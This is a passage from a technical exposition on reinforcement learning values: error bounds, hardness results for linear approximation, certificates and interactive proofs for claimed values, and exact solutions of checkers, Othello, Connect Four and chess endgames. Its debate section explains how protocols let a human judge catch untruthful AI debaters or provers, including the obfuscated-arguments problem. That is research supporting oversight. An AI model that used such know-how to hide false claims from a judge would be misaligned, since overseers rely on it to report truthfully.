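This is 20ε for γ = 0.9 and 200ε for γ = 0.99. Kearns and colleagues prove a version that also allows occasional larger mistakes, and credit Singh and Yee with a similar result from 1994. If the agent instead has estimates of V* and looks one step ahead, the bound is 2γε/(1 − γ), because discounting shrinks the errors before the agent compares the actions.

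An agent can lose the full amount. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.98, and γ = 0.9. The actions' Q* values are 10 and 9.98. If the agent estimates both as 9.99, each estimate is off by only 0.01, but the agent may choose the second action forever. Its discounted return is then 9.8 instead of 10, a loss of 0.2, which is 20 times the error in each estimate.

The loss is often smaller than the bound. In the sand-castle example, errors of 0.02 can change which action looks best, and the bound allows a loss of 0.4. But an agent that always digs first gets 0.62 instead of 0.69, so an agent can lose little even when its estimates make the wrong action look best.

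The bound applies only if the errors stay below ε in every state the agent visits. A small average error over all states isn't enough, since the agent may spend all its time in the few states with large errors.

### Values that are linear in known features

A good approximation may also exist in a compact form that is hard to find. The simplest form is a weighted sum of features. In chess, the features could be the numbers of pieces of each kind, with a weight of 9 for a queen and 5 for a rook. Q* is linear in d features if the same d weights give Q*(s, a) for every state and action. Someone who knows the features then needs only d numbers to describe the whole function.

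Finding the weights is easy if nothing is random. Krishnamurthy's lecture notes on the limits of linear function approximation (2022, *Lecture 10*) give a depth-first search that needs on the order of dH episodes. At each step of the horizon, the search computes Q* exactly for at most d actions with linearly independent features. The value of any other action follows by linear algebra, so the search doesn't have to explore what comes after it.

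This method fails if the values are only approximately linear. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) return to the binary tree with one rewarded leaf. They give each state a feature vector of length 1, with any two vectors nearly at right angles. About 28,000 features are enough for 2^50 states if the overlap between any two vectors may be up to 0.1. At each level of the tree, the vector of the state on the path to the reward can serve as the weights. The weighted sum is then 1 for that state and at most 0.1 for every other state, so it approximates Q* to within 0.1.

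But the features would be the same wherever the reward was, so they don't help the agent choose which leaf to try. The agent still needs exponentially many attempts, even though it knows exactly where every action leads. The obstacle is the amount of data required, and Du and colleagues explicitly don't consider computing time.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that exact linearity doesn't remove this barrier. In its construction, a single action, out of exponentially many, is best in every state. Any other action gives no reward until the last step, when the agent receives a random reward with an extremely small average. The planner must therefore either try a huge number of actions or reach the last step a huge number of times, and the number of simulator calls it needs is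 exponential in the smaller of d and H.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems in which V* and Q* are both exactly linear, there are only two or three actions, and taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Polynomially many samples contain enough information to find a good policy for these problems. But no polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

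Their proof starts with a formula that has v variables and at most one satisfying assignment, w*. A state consists of an assignment w and the number of steps taken so far, l. The environment picks the first clause that w doesn't satisfy, and the agent flips one of its three variables. Since w* satisfies this clause, at least one of the three must differ from w*, so the agent can always move closer. If it reaches w* or runs out of steps, it receives a reward of 1 with probability

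(1 − (l + distance from w to w*)/(H + v))^r

where r is a fixed whole number and H, the maximum number of steps, is v^r. This expression is also the optimal value of every state, because a perfect agent gets one step closer to w* with each action.

The distance is a linear function of the bits of w*, so the value is a polynomial of degree r in those bits. The products of up to r bits of w* can therefore serve as the weights, and finding them means finding the satisfying assignment. With 100 variables and r = 2, there are at most 20,000 weights.

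An agent that runs out of steps has such a small chance of a reward that a polynomial-time algorithm would almost certainly never see one. We can therefore simulate the environment without knowing w* by always giving a reward of 0 in those cases. If a fast planner could find a nearly optimal policy in this simulation, the policy would lead to w*.

The result depends on noise in the rewards. If the agent received the exact number instead of a random 0 or 1, even a tiny reward at the end would reveal the distance to w*, and the agent could find w* by flipping one variable at a time. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result to an exponential lower bound, assuming that randomized algorithms need exponential time to decide whether formulas are satisfiable.

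The problem becomes easy again if the values of every policy are exactly linear and a simulator is available. Karimi and Tan (2025) prove in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* that if the values are linear only for the policies in a certain set, it can be NP-hard to find a policy within 0.05 of the best one in that set.

| Result | What is linear in the features | Barrier |
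|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy | Q*, exactly, with nothing random | None |
| Du and colleagues | The values of every policy, approximately | Data |
| Weisz and colleagues | Q*, exactly | Data |
| Kane and colleagues (2022) | V* and Q*, exactly | Computation |
| Karimi and Tan | The values of a set of policies, exactly | Computation |

The size of the approximation error matters too. According to Weisz and colleagues, if d features approximate the values of every policy to within ε, a planner can efficiently get to within about √d · ε of the optimum, but getting to within about ε can take exponentially many calls. With 28,000 features and an error of 0.1, √d · ε is about 17, so the guarantee is useless in the binary tree, where the largest possible value is 1.

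### When only the exact answer is hard

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies agents that get K attempts at a task and keep only their best total reward. Developers often evaluate language models this way on programming and mathematics problems.

The best action depends on what happened earlier. Suppose an agent has two attempts and is scored on the better result. A safe action gives 1/2 with probability 0.9, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 1/4. The best fixed plan uses each action once and has an expected score of 0.5875. An agent that starts with the safe action, then takes the risky one if the safe one worked and repeats the safe one if it failed, has an expected score of 0.6075.

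Poiani and colleagues prove that, besides its current state and its place in the sequence of attempts, the agent needs to remember only the best total so far and the total in the current attempt. But there may be exponentially many possible totals. If the agent can collect or skip rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every combination gives a different total. Deciding whether an action is best to within an exponentially small margin is NP-hard, even if the input lists every state. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

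Rounding the rewards to a grid with spacing κ leaves only about H/κ possible totals over H steps, and the resulting policy loses at most 2κH. With 50 steps and a spacing of 0.01, there are about 5,000 totals instead of up to 2^50, and the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 50. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions, steps and attempts, and in 1/κ.

Rounding works here because the difficulty lies in tiny differences between totals. It wouldn't help in the construction by Kane and colleagues, where an agent that fails to find the satisfying assignment loses almost everything.

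### An example with a pseudorandom generator

An approximation can be almost perfect on average and still fail wherever there is a reward to win. The following example shows this with a short proof, though it isn't a published result.

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that turns an n-bit seed into a 2n-bit string in polynomial time. Assume that no efficient program can tell G's outputs from random strings, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every c. The starting state is a 2n-bit string y. The agent writes an n-bit string x one bit at a time, then gets a reward of 1 if G(x) = y and 0 otherwise. There is no discount.

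The reward and the environment model have short descriptions and are quick to compute. V*(y) is 1 if some seed produces y, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute V*(y) by trying all 2^n seeds.

There are 2^(2n) possible strings but at most 2^n outputs of G, so V* is 0 on all but at most a 2^−n share of the starting states. For n = 300, that share is about 5 × 10^−91, so guessing zero everywhere is almost always right. The same is true after the agent has written some of the bits, because it can then reach even fewer strings y.

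Now take any efficient program that answers 0 or 1. Let p be the probability that it answers 1 on G(x) for a random seed x, and let q be the probability that it answers 1 on a random string y. These must be almost equal, or the program could tell G's outputs from random strings. On random strings, the answer 1 is nearly always wrong, so the program's error rate is at least q − 2^−n. On G's outputs, the answer 0 is always wrong, so the error rate is 1 − p. The two error rates add up to at least

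1 − (p − q) − 2^−n

which is almost 1. A program that is right on 99% of random strings must therefore be wrong on almost 99% of G's outputs. The simplest guesses all keep to this limit:

| Guess for V*(y) | Average error over all y | Worst-case error | Average error on G's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | At most 2^−n | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 everywhere | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 everywhere | At least 1 − 2^−n | 1 | 0 |

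For large n, no efficient program has a worst-case error below 1/2. If one did, rounding its answers to the nearest whole number would give V* exactly, and both error rates would be zero. So in the worst case, no efficient program does better than answering 1/2 every time.

Knowing that some x works doesn't help the agent write it, so the last row doesn't show that the values of G's outputs are easy to compute. To write x, the agent needs the values of the states that follow, which show whether the bits written so far can still lead to a reward. If an efficient program gave those values correctly, the agent could compare the two possible next states at each step and recover a seed in n steps.

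No efficient agent can do this for more than a tiny share of seeds. Otherwise, someone could give the agent an unknown string y, let it write an x and check whether G(x) = y. The check would succeed noticeably often on G's outputs but on at most a 2^−n share of random strings, so they could tell the two apart. Every efficient agent therefore earns almost nothing on average on starting states produced by G, while a perfect agent always earns 1.

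As in the binary tree, the reward is at the end of one path, or very few, among 2^n. Here, though, y and G together determine which seeds work, so the agent has all the data it needs and the barrier is computation. If polynomial-size circuits also cannot distinguish G's outputs from random strings, the same proof shows that no circuit of that size can store the values.

The accuracy of the guess "zero everywhere" depends on how the starting states are chosen. If y is a random string, an agent that relies on this guess loses at most 2^−n on average, and training on such strings would not push a neural network to learn anything else. But the guess is wrong every time if someone picks a secret x and publishes y = G(x).

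## Proofs about checking a claimed value

In the generator example, anyone who knows a seed x with G(x) = y can prove that V*(y) is 1 by publishing x. Proving that another string has value 0 means ruling out all 2^n seeds.

If an agent sets the variables of a formula and gets a reward of 1 for making it true, a satisfying assignment proves that the value is 1. If every value of 0 also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

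It also matters whether the claim is about one state or a whole value function, such as a neural network that gives a value for every state.

### Lower bounds for one state

A policy certifies a lower bound, because V*(s) is at least as large as the expected total reward of any policy that starts in s. A checker with a simulator can run the policy many times and average the totals. If each total lies between 0 and B, the chance of overestimating the policy's value by more than ε is at most δ after

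N = B² · ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, B is 10, so an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 99% require about 23,000 runs, however many states there are. If the average is 7, the checker can conclude that V*(s) is at least 6.9. Each run can stop after 44 steps, because ignoring later rewards only makes the bound more cautious. That comes to about a million simulator calls, compared with 10^872 for sparse sampling, which has to find good actions by itself.

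The claimant can name one action at a time while the checker simulates the environment, instead of writing down the whole policy. As long as the claimant can't foresee the random events, no choice of actions has an expected total reward above V*(s). This works even if no small circuit can represent a good policy, as in the MDP that Allender and colleagues built from a prover and a verifier.

### Upper bounds for one state

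An upper bound has to cover every policy, because a policy that earns 6.9 doesn't rule out another that earns 9. One certificate for an upper bound is a function W that satisfies the inequalities from linear programming. These require W(s) in every state s to be at least as large as W's Bellman update, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with W in place of V*.

Whatever action the agent takes, W(s) is then at least the present reward plus the discounted average of W at the next state. Applying this inequality over k successive steps shows that W(s) is at least the expected discounted reward from those steps plus γ^k times the average of W afterwards. This last term goes to zero as k grows, so no policy can have an expected discounted return from s greater than W(s).

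In the corridor, rounding the values up to 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 gives a valid W. Cell 2 passes, for example, because 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is less than 0.73. Raising a single entry can make W invalid, even though the new entry is still an upper bound on that cell's value. If the entry for cell 3 were 0.9, cell 2 would fail, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is more than 0.73.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, use such certificates to catch errors in software that analyzes MDPs. They study problems without a discount, where a false lower bound can satisfy the Bellman equation. Suppose an agent can only wait or walk into a dead end, so it can never reach the goal. The claim that its state is worth 1 still satisfies the equation, because waiting leads back to the same state, which the claim also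 values at 1. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number to each state, which limits the distance to the goal along actions that support the claimed value. Waiting brings the agent no closer to the goal, so no finite number works and the claim fails.

They added the certificates to an existing program, Storm, and used a proof assistant to verify a separate checker. Ordinary rounding often broke the inequalities, so they made the program round upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Checking the certificates also helped them find bugs in their code.

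Their checker goes through a full list of states. With 300 variables, it would have to check 2^300 inequalities, even for a claim about one state. In a two-player game, a strategy for the opponent also gives an upper bound. The proof that the game of checkers is a draw contains a strategy for each side. But the checker then has to consider every possible reply, because a random sample could miss the one that defeats the strategy.

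### Checking a whole value function

Suppose that someone supplies a small circuit that gives a value for every state and every number of remaining steps. Liberatore calls it consistent if some policy earns exactly those values. The policy doesn't have to be optimal. He compares three tasks:

| What the checker receives | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A small policy | Does it earn more than k? | PP-complete |
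| A small circuit for a value function | Is it consistent? | coNP-complete |
| A size limit and a number k | Does a consistent circuit within the limit give the starting state a value of at least k? | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

These results assume a succinct model with a list of actions, polynomially many steps and no discount. For the two questions about value functions, a small circuit must also list the possible outcomes of each action.

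Evaluating a policy exactly means adding up the rewards of exponentially many possible histories. Sampling can't replace this sum, because two policies' values can differ by as little as 2^−n, where n is the number of variables. With 300 variables, detecting such a difference could take around 2^600 runs.

A value function already contains the intermediate results, so the checker only has to compare each state's value with the values of its possible successors. A single state where no action fits proves that the circuit is inconsistent, which is why the problem is in coNP. The question in the last row has the form "there is a circuit such that for every state the values fit", and the two quantifiers put it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

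Liberatore proves that checking consistency is coNP-hard with a very simple value function. Take any formula Q with n variables:

1. A state is an assignment of true or false to the n variables.
2. The only action picks a variable at random and changes its value.
3. The reward is 1 in states that make Q true and 0 in all others.
4. The claimed value is 0 in every state, for any number of remaining steps.

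The claim that every state has value zero is correct exactly when no assignment satisfies Q, because the agent then never gets a reward, whereas a state with a satisfying assignment has a value of at least 1. With only one action, there is only one policy, so a consistent value function is also V*. The difficulty can't come from the claimed circuit either, since it always outputs 0.

Spot checks don't help much here. Suppose Q has 300 variables and exactly one solution. The Bellman equation for "zero everywhere" then fails at only one of the 2^300 states, and a million random checks would find that state with probability about 5 × 10^−85. In general, if the equation fails at a fraction p of the states, finding a failure with 99% probability takes about 4.6/p random checks. That is about 460 checks if p is 1%, but 4.6 million if p is one in a million.

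Claimed values can be wrong at every state even when the equation that checks them fails at only one. If the agent could choose which variable to change and had at least 300 steps, it could reach the solution from any state, so every state would have a value of at least 1. But the equation for "zero everywhere" would still fail only at the solution, because every other state has a reward of 0 and successors with a claimed value of 0.

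### From Bellman errors to value errors

The Bellman error of a function V at a state s is the gap between V(s) and its Bellman update. If rewards are discounted, the largest Bellman error over all states limits how far V can be from the true value function.

Let e be the largest Bellman error and d the largest gap between V and V*. V differs from its own update by at most e, and that update differs from V* by at most γd, as in the proof that only V* satisfies the Bellman equation. So d is at most e + γd, which gives

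d ≤ e / (1 − γ)

With e = 0.01, the values are within 0.1 of V* if γ is 0.9, and within 1 if γ is 0.99. The error can equal the bound. For example, with one state, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, V* is 10. Updating a claimed value of 9 gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, so the Bellman error is 0.1 and the value error is 1.

If the Bellman error of V is at most e in every state, adding e/(1 − γ) to V in every state also gives a valid upper certificate W. A trained value network with such a guarantee therefore provides an upper bound on the value of every state. A small average error is not enough. In the example where the agent chooses which variable to change, the average Bellman error is only 2^−300, but every value is wrong by at least 1.

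### Questioning an untrusted prover

A checker can verify more by asking unpredictable questions. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) gives the example of a prover who claims that two networks of points and links have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its points and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures are really the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

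IP is the class of problems in which a prover can convince a verifier through a conversation like the one in the MDP by Allender and colleagues. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that, whenever the number of steps is polynomial, a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that V*(s) ≥ θ or that V*(s) < θ, whichever is true. An upper bound can therefore be proved in a short conversation even though it may have no short certificate.

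The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Take an MDP with no choices, where two coin tosses set x₁ and x₂ to 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Three of the four outcomes give a reward, so the starting state is worth 3/4. To verify the 3, the checker represents "x₁ or x₂" by the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

which has the right value whenever both variables are 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only remainders after division by 101 count.

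1. The prover claims that the four values of g add up to 3, and sends the polynomial X + 1 as the sum of g(X, 0) and g(X, 1).
2. The checker adds its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which gives 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed. The checker then picks a random number for x₁, say 3. The prover must now defend the claim that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 4.
3. The prover sends 3 − 2X as the formula for g(3, X). Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4.
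4. The checker picks a random number for x₂, say 5. The prover's formula gives −7, and the checker calculates g(3, 5) = 3 + 5 − 15 = −7 directly. The checker accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 4. The true formula, X + 1, would fail the first test, so the prover would have to send a false one, such as 2X + 1, which agrees with X + 1 only at X = 0. If the checker picks 3, the prover must defend a sum of 7 when the true sum is 4. The prover could send 3 + X, which passes the next test but agrees with the true 3 − 2X only at X = 0. If the checker then picks 5, the prover's formula gives 8 instead of −7. The prover escapes detection only if the checker happens to pick a number where the false and true formulas agree, which has a probability of at most 2/101.

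With 300 variables, the sum has 2^300 terms, but the checker receives only 300 one-variable polynomials and evaluates g once. If no variable is raised to a power above 400 and the arithmetic is modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most about 5 × 10^−14. An agent's choices are harder to handle because each is expressed as "there is", and writing that as a polynomial can double the powers each time. The proof of IP = PSPACE therefore adds rounds that reduce the powers.

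The prover may still need exponential time. If the number of steps has no limit, one prover isn't enough for every MDP unless EXPTIME equals PSPACE.

Czerner and colleagues built a program, iSMC, that uses this kind of protocol to certify properties of hardware and software models, such as whether a system can always reach a certain state. When the prover had up to 15 minutes, the checker never took more than 3.6 seconds. A wrong answer would have passed with probability at most 2.54 × 10^−7. But iSMC's solver took on average almost six times as long as an established program that doesn't produce certificates.

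### Debate

The sum-check protocol needs a formula for the reward, because the checker evaluates it at points like x₁ = 3 that don't correspond to any state. If the reward is a person's judgment, there is no such formula. For example, if x₁ is 1 when a contract includes a certain clause and 0 when it doesn't, a person can judge the contract in either case, but there is no contract to judge at x₁ = 3.

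A second prover can remove the need for a formula. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed applying this to AI by having two systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges who is right. They proved that debaters with unlimited computing power can help a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE.

In one possible debate about a value, Alice claims a value for the starting state and lists the values of all its possible successors. If her numbers satisfy the Bellman equation but her first claim is false, at least one successor's value must also be false. Bob points to it, and Alice defends that value in the same way. At the last step, the judge compares her claim with the actual reward. With two actions, two outcomes each and 300 steps, the judge sees at most 1,200 successor values instead of 4^300 histories.

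The judge may need to read even less. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which is about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. The paper's theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

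That assumption matters because Bob has to know which of Alice's claims is false, and finding out can be as hard as computing the values himself. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime. She splits the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. A fast test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but if it is the product of two large primes, both may be unable to tell which interval claim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

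*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids it by making Alice write out the whole computation. An honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs a constant number of human judgments. The theorem assumes that the computation takes polynomial time, so it doesn't cover values that only an exponential search can find. If human judgments are random, the theorem also assumes that a change of ε in their probabilities changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kε, and the number of judgments needed grows with K².

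In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice doesn't have to write everything out. Bob estimates the probability that each of her subclaims is true, and Alice earns a reward by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false but nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice gains little by challenging him. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after its authors found an error in the main theorem.

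*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for every question. In its main example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice names 66 of 99 papers as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, without knowing which examples are false. If Alice had named only 50 papers, a single false example could change the answer, and Bob's chance of catching it could be as low as 1/50.

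Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is about 4 for 66 papers and 50 for 50 papers. Alice loses at once if her argument exceeds an agreed limit on ρ. When an argument has d levels of subclaims, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false claim. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions give him a 99% chance of catching it at least once. Checking all 99 subclaims of every claim through five levels would take more than nine billion judgments. An honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument within the limit and answer its subclaims.

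In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to debate because real AI systems may not be equally capable, and both may be untruthful. They use a single prover and assume either that the result stays the same when a small share of the judgments are wrong, or that the judgments follow a low-degree polynomial. The first assumption makes spot checks effective. If the result stays the same with errors in up to 1% of the judgments, the checker needs to verify on the order of a hundred of them, provided the prover can't break the protocol's cryptography.

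None of these protocols lets efficient debaters check that a huge search space is empty. Suppose Alice claims that a binary tree with 50 levels of branches contains no reward. She can split this into claims about the left and right halves, and so on down to single leaves. If one leaf has a reward, one of the two claims is false at each level, so ρ is 2 and Bob, choosing at random, finds the reward with probability 2^−50. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if Bob and the judge can only look at leaves one at a time. If Alice instead claims that the tree contains a reward, she only has to name the leaf.

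## Games computed in full

A space of 2^300 states is too large to search exhaustively, but some games are small enough to compute in full. Programs have computed the exact value of every position in Connect Four and of every chess position with up to seven pieces. The rules of these games fit on a few pages, and the results show how much computation and storage the values take at particular sizes.

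In these games, a position is worth 1 if the player to move can force a win, −1 if the opponent can, and 0 otherwise.

### Retrograde analysis

Searching forward from each position separately would repeat most of the work. Retrograde analysis starts with finished games and works backward:

1. List every position, including whose turn it is.
2. Label the finished positions. In chess, for example, a player in checkmate has lost.
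3. Label a position "won" if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Label a position "lost" if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no labels change. The remaining positions are draws.

For example, suppose two players take turns moving a token between six points, and a player who can't move loses:

| Token at | Possible moves | Label for the player to move | Round |
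|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Lost | 0 |
| B | A or C | Won | 1 |
| C | B | Lost | 2 |
| D | C or E | Won | 3 |
| E | D or F | Draw | Never labeled |
| F | B or E | Draw | Never labeled |

A player at B wins by moving to A. A player at C has to move to B, which lets the opponent win, so a player at D wins by moving to C. E and F never get a label. A player at E avoids D by moving to F, a player at F avoids B by moving back to E, and the game goes on forever.

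The method is a form of backward induction without a fixed horizon. A program can save time by applying the rules in reverse. Every position that leads to a newly lost position is won. A position that leads to a newly won one may be lost, but the program must check its other moves first. The work is roughly proportional to the number of positions and moves.

In chess and checkers, captured pieces don't return to the board, so a program can solve all the positions with few pieces before adding another. Chess pawns complicate the order because they can turn into other pieces. According to *Op1*, an article on the blog of the chess website Lichess, a table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endgames.

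### Solving the opening or every position

A game is weakly solved if someone has found the value of its opening position and a strategy that achieves it. A strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise. An ultra-weak solution gives the opening's value without a strategy. Mathematicians know that the first player can win the board game Hex, for example, but nobody has found a winning strategy for large boards.

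Weak solutions take much less work because a strategy needs only one good move for each of the player's own turns, although it must include a reply to every move by the opponent. If players have b moves available on each turn and the game lasts d turns, there are about b^d lines of play. Alpha-beta search, which skips moves once they can no longer affect the result, examines only about b^(d/2) of them in the best case.

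Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that perfect play leads to a draw. They used retrograde analysis for the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, about one in 13 million. Other programs then searched forward from the opening until they reached these positions. The search had to cover only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. The project ran from 1989 to 2007 with a pause in the late 1990s, and its computing times depended on the hardware as much as on the game. The tables for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute at first, but only a month when the team repeated the work in 2001.

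Takizawa (2023) showed in *Othello is Solved* that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is also a draw. Takizawa first used an existing program, Edax, to estimate the values of almost three million positions with 50 empty squares. If 2,587 of these estimates were right, the opening position had to be a draw. Confirming them required solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would take about 1,300 years to search that many.

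Takizawa's program never loses, but it may fail to win after its opponent blunders. The checkers proof has the same gap. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, proposed closing it without a full table by covering every position that can arise when at least one player sticks to a fixed choice of best moves. In Connect Four, this takes 9,074 times fewer positions than a strong solution if the search always tries the best move first. Almost all positions in a full table therefore arise only if both players depart from those moves. Takizawa completed such a solution for Othello on a 6×6 board, whereas an attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after four trillion.

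### Chess endgames

Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10^40 and 10^50, far too many for a complete table, but tables can cover endgames with only a few pieces. In 2018, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished tables for all 424 trillion positions with seven pieces, counting the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the announcement by revoof, describes five months of work on two machines, one with 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

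In one of these positions, the winning side needs 1,034 half-moves (moves by one player) to force a winning capture, so a search that stopped after 1,000 would not reach it. The usual 50-move rule would make that game a draw, so the tables also account for the rule.

A player who knows only which positions are won could move among them forever without winning, so the tables also store a distance to the next capture, pawn move or checkmate. A discount factor would serve a similar purpose, since it makes an earlier win worth more than a later one.

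There are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions with eight pieces, and nobody has tables for all of them. In February 2026, Lichess published Marc Bourzutschky's tables for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file block each other's path. Neither pawn can reach the far end of the board until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value, so the program could skip eight-piece endgames without such a pair. The tables cover 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endgames that players reach.

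De Man has written a program that could generate the rest. In the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), where he posts as syzygy, he estimated that the full set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and said that one machine would need many decades. By early June 2026, he had finished three of the 2,520 tables.

One of these tables, for a king and five knights against a king and queen, shows how hard it is to get every value right. Bourzutschky counted 459 more wins with White to move and 2,279 more losses with Black to move than de Man did, out of about 223 billion positions. A check of such a table should cover the distances as well as the outcomes, as with the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues.

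### Computing time and storage

Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, stored the complete solution of Connect Four as binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a network of yes-or-no questions, each about one variable of the position. Each answer leads to another question or to a final "true" or "false". For each number of discs on the board, separate diagrams represent the won positions and the lost positions. Böck describes a position with 50 variables, so evaluating a diagram takes at most 50 questions. The diagrams stay small when many positions lead to the same remaining questions, because a diagram stores those questions only once.

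Böck's program worked forward to find all the positions with each number of discs, then worked backward from the full board. It handled whole sets of positions at once instead of labeling them one by one.

The table compares this solution with the others. A dash means that the source gives no figure or that the measure doesn't apply.

| Game | Solved for | Positions | Computing time | Storage | How to get a value | Stored bits per position |
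|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7×6 board | Every position | 4.5 × 10^12 | 47 hours on one core | 89.6 GB | Follow a decision diagram | 0.16 |
| Checkers, up to 10 pieces | Every position | 3.9 × 10^13 | 1989 to 2005, with a pause | 237 GB | Decompress part of a table | 0.05 |
| Checkers, whole game | Opening | 5 × 10^20 | Until 2007; about 10^14 positions searched | About 10^7 positions, plus the tables above | Follow the stored strategy, then search for about two minutes | — |
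| Othello | Opening | 10^28 | About 1,300 years on one core | Results for 1.5 × 10^9 positions | Look up early positions and search from later ones | — |
| Chess, 7 pieces | Every position | 4.2 × 10^14 | 5 months on two machines | 18.4 TB | Read a compressed table | 0.35 |
| Chess, 8 pieces with opposing pawns | Almost every position of this kind | 5.0 × 10^14 | — | 63 TiB (69 TB) | Read one or two compressed blocks | 1.1 |
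| Chess, all 8-piece positions | Not yet solved | 3.8 × 10^16 | Many decades on one machine (estimate) | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) | — | 0.3 to 0.4 |

Without compression, a choice between win, draw and loss takes about 1.58 bits. The checkers tables use about a thirtieth of that per position. They store only the outcomes, in a fixed order of positions, so a program can calculate where to find each one.

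The chess tables also include distances, which makes their figures higher. The format affects size too. The older Lomonosov tables for seven-piece chess take up about 100 TB, or 1.9 bits per position, more than five times as much as the newer tables for the same endgames.

Some of the compression comes from some outcomes being more common than others. In de Man's table for a king and four knights against a king and two rooks, the player to move wins 24% of the positions, draws 73% and loses 3%. If these outcomes were scattered at random, storing them would take about one bit per position. The file of outcomes uses 0.29 bits per position, so the values must have structure beyond these percentages.

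But even looking up a position in the table includes a one-move search. In many positions, the player can reach a draw by capturing a piece at once. The table may label such a position as a loss if that compresses better, because the program using the table checks captures itself.

### Searching again instead of storing

Connect Four shows how much storage a longer search can save. In a 2026 discussion of *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, the computer scientist John Tromp described a 12 KB table of roughly 68,000 positions, each with eight discs on the board. With this table, a search program finds the best move from any position within seconds. Böck's diagrams are about seven million times larger and give the outcome almost immediately.

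Without a table of stored outcomes, Böck's search took 128 seconds to confirm that the first player can force a win from the empty board on the 41st move. With the outcomes stored in diagrams, it took 9.2 seconds. It still had to search because the diagrams don't record how long a win takes.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how much storage or search it would take to solve checkers with only one method. A table of every position would take about 10^18 bytes, even with excellent compression. Search alone would have to examine about 10^21 positions, even under assumptions they call unreasonably optimistic. By combining the two, they needed only 237 GB of tables and a search of about 10^14 positions. They kept only the top of the proof because the complete version would have taken many tens of terabytes, so some requests set off a new two-minute search.

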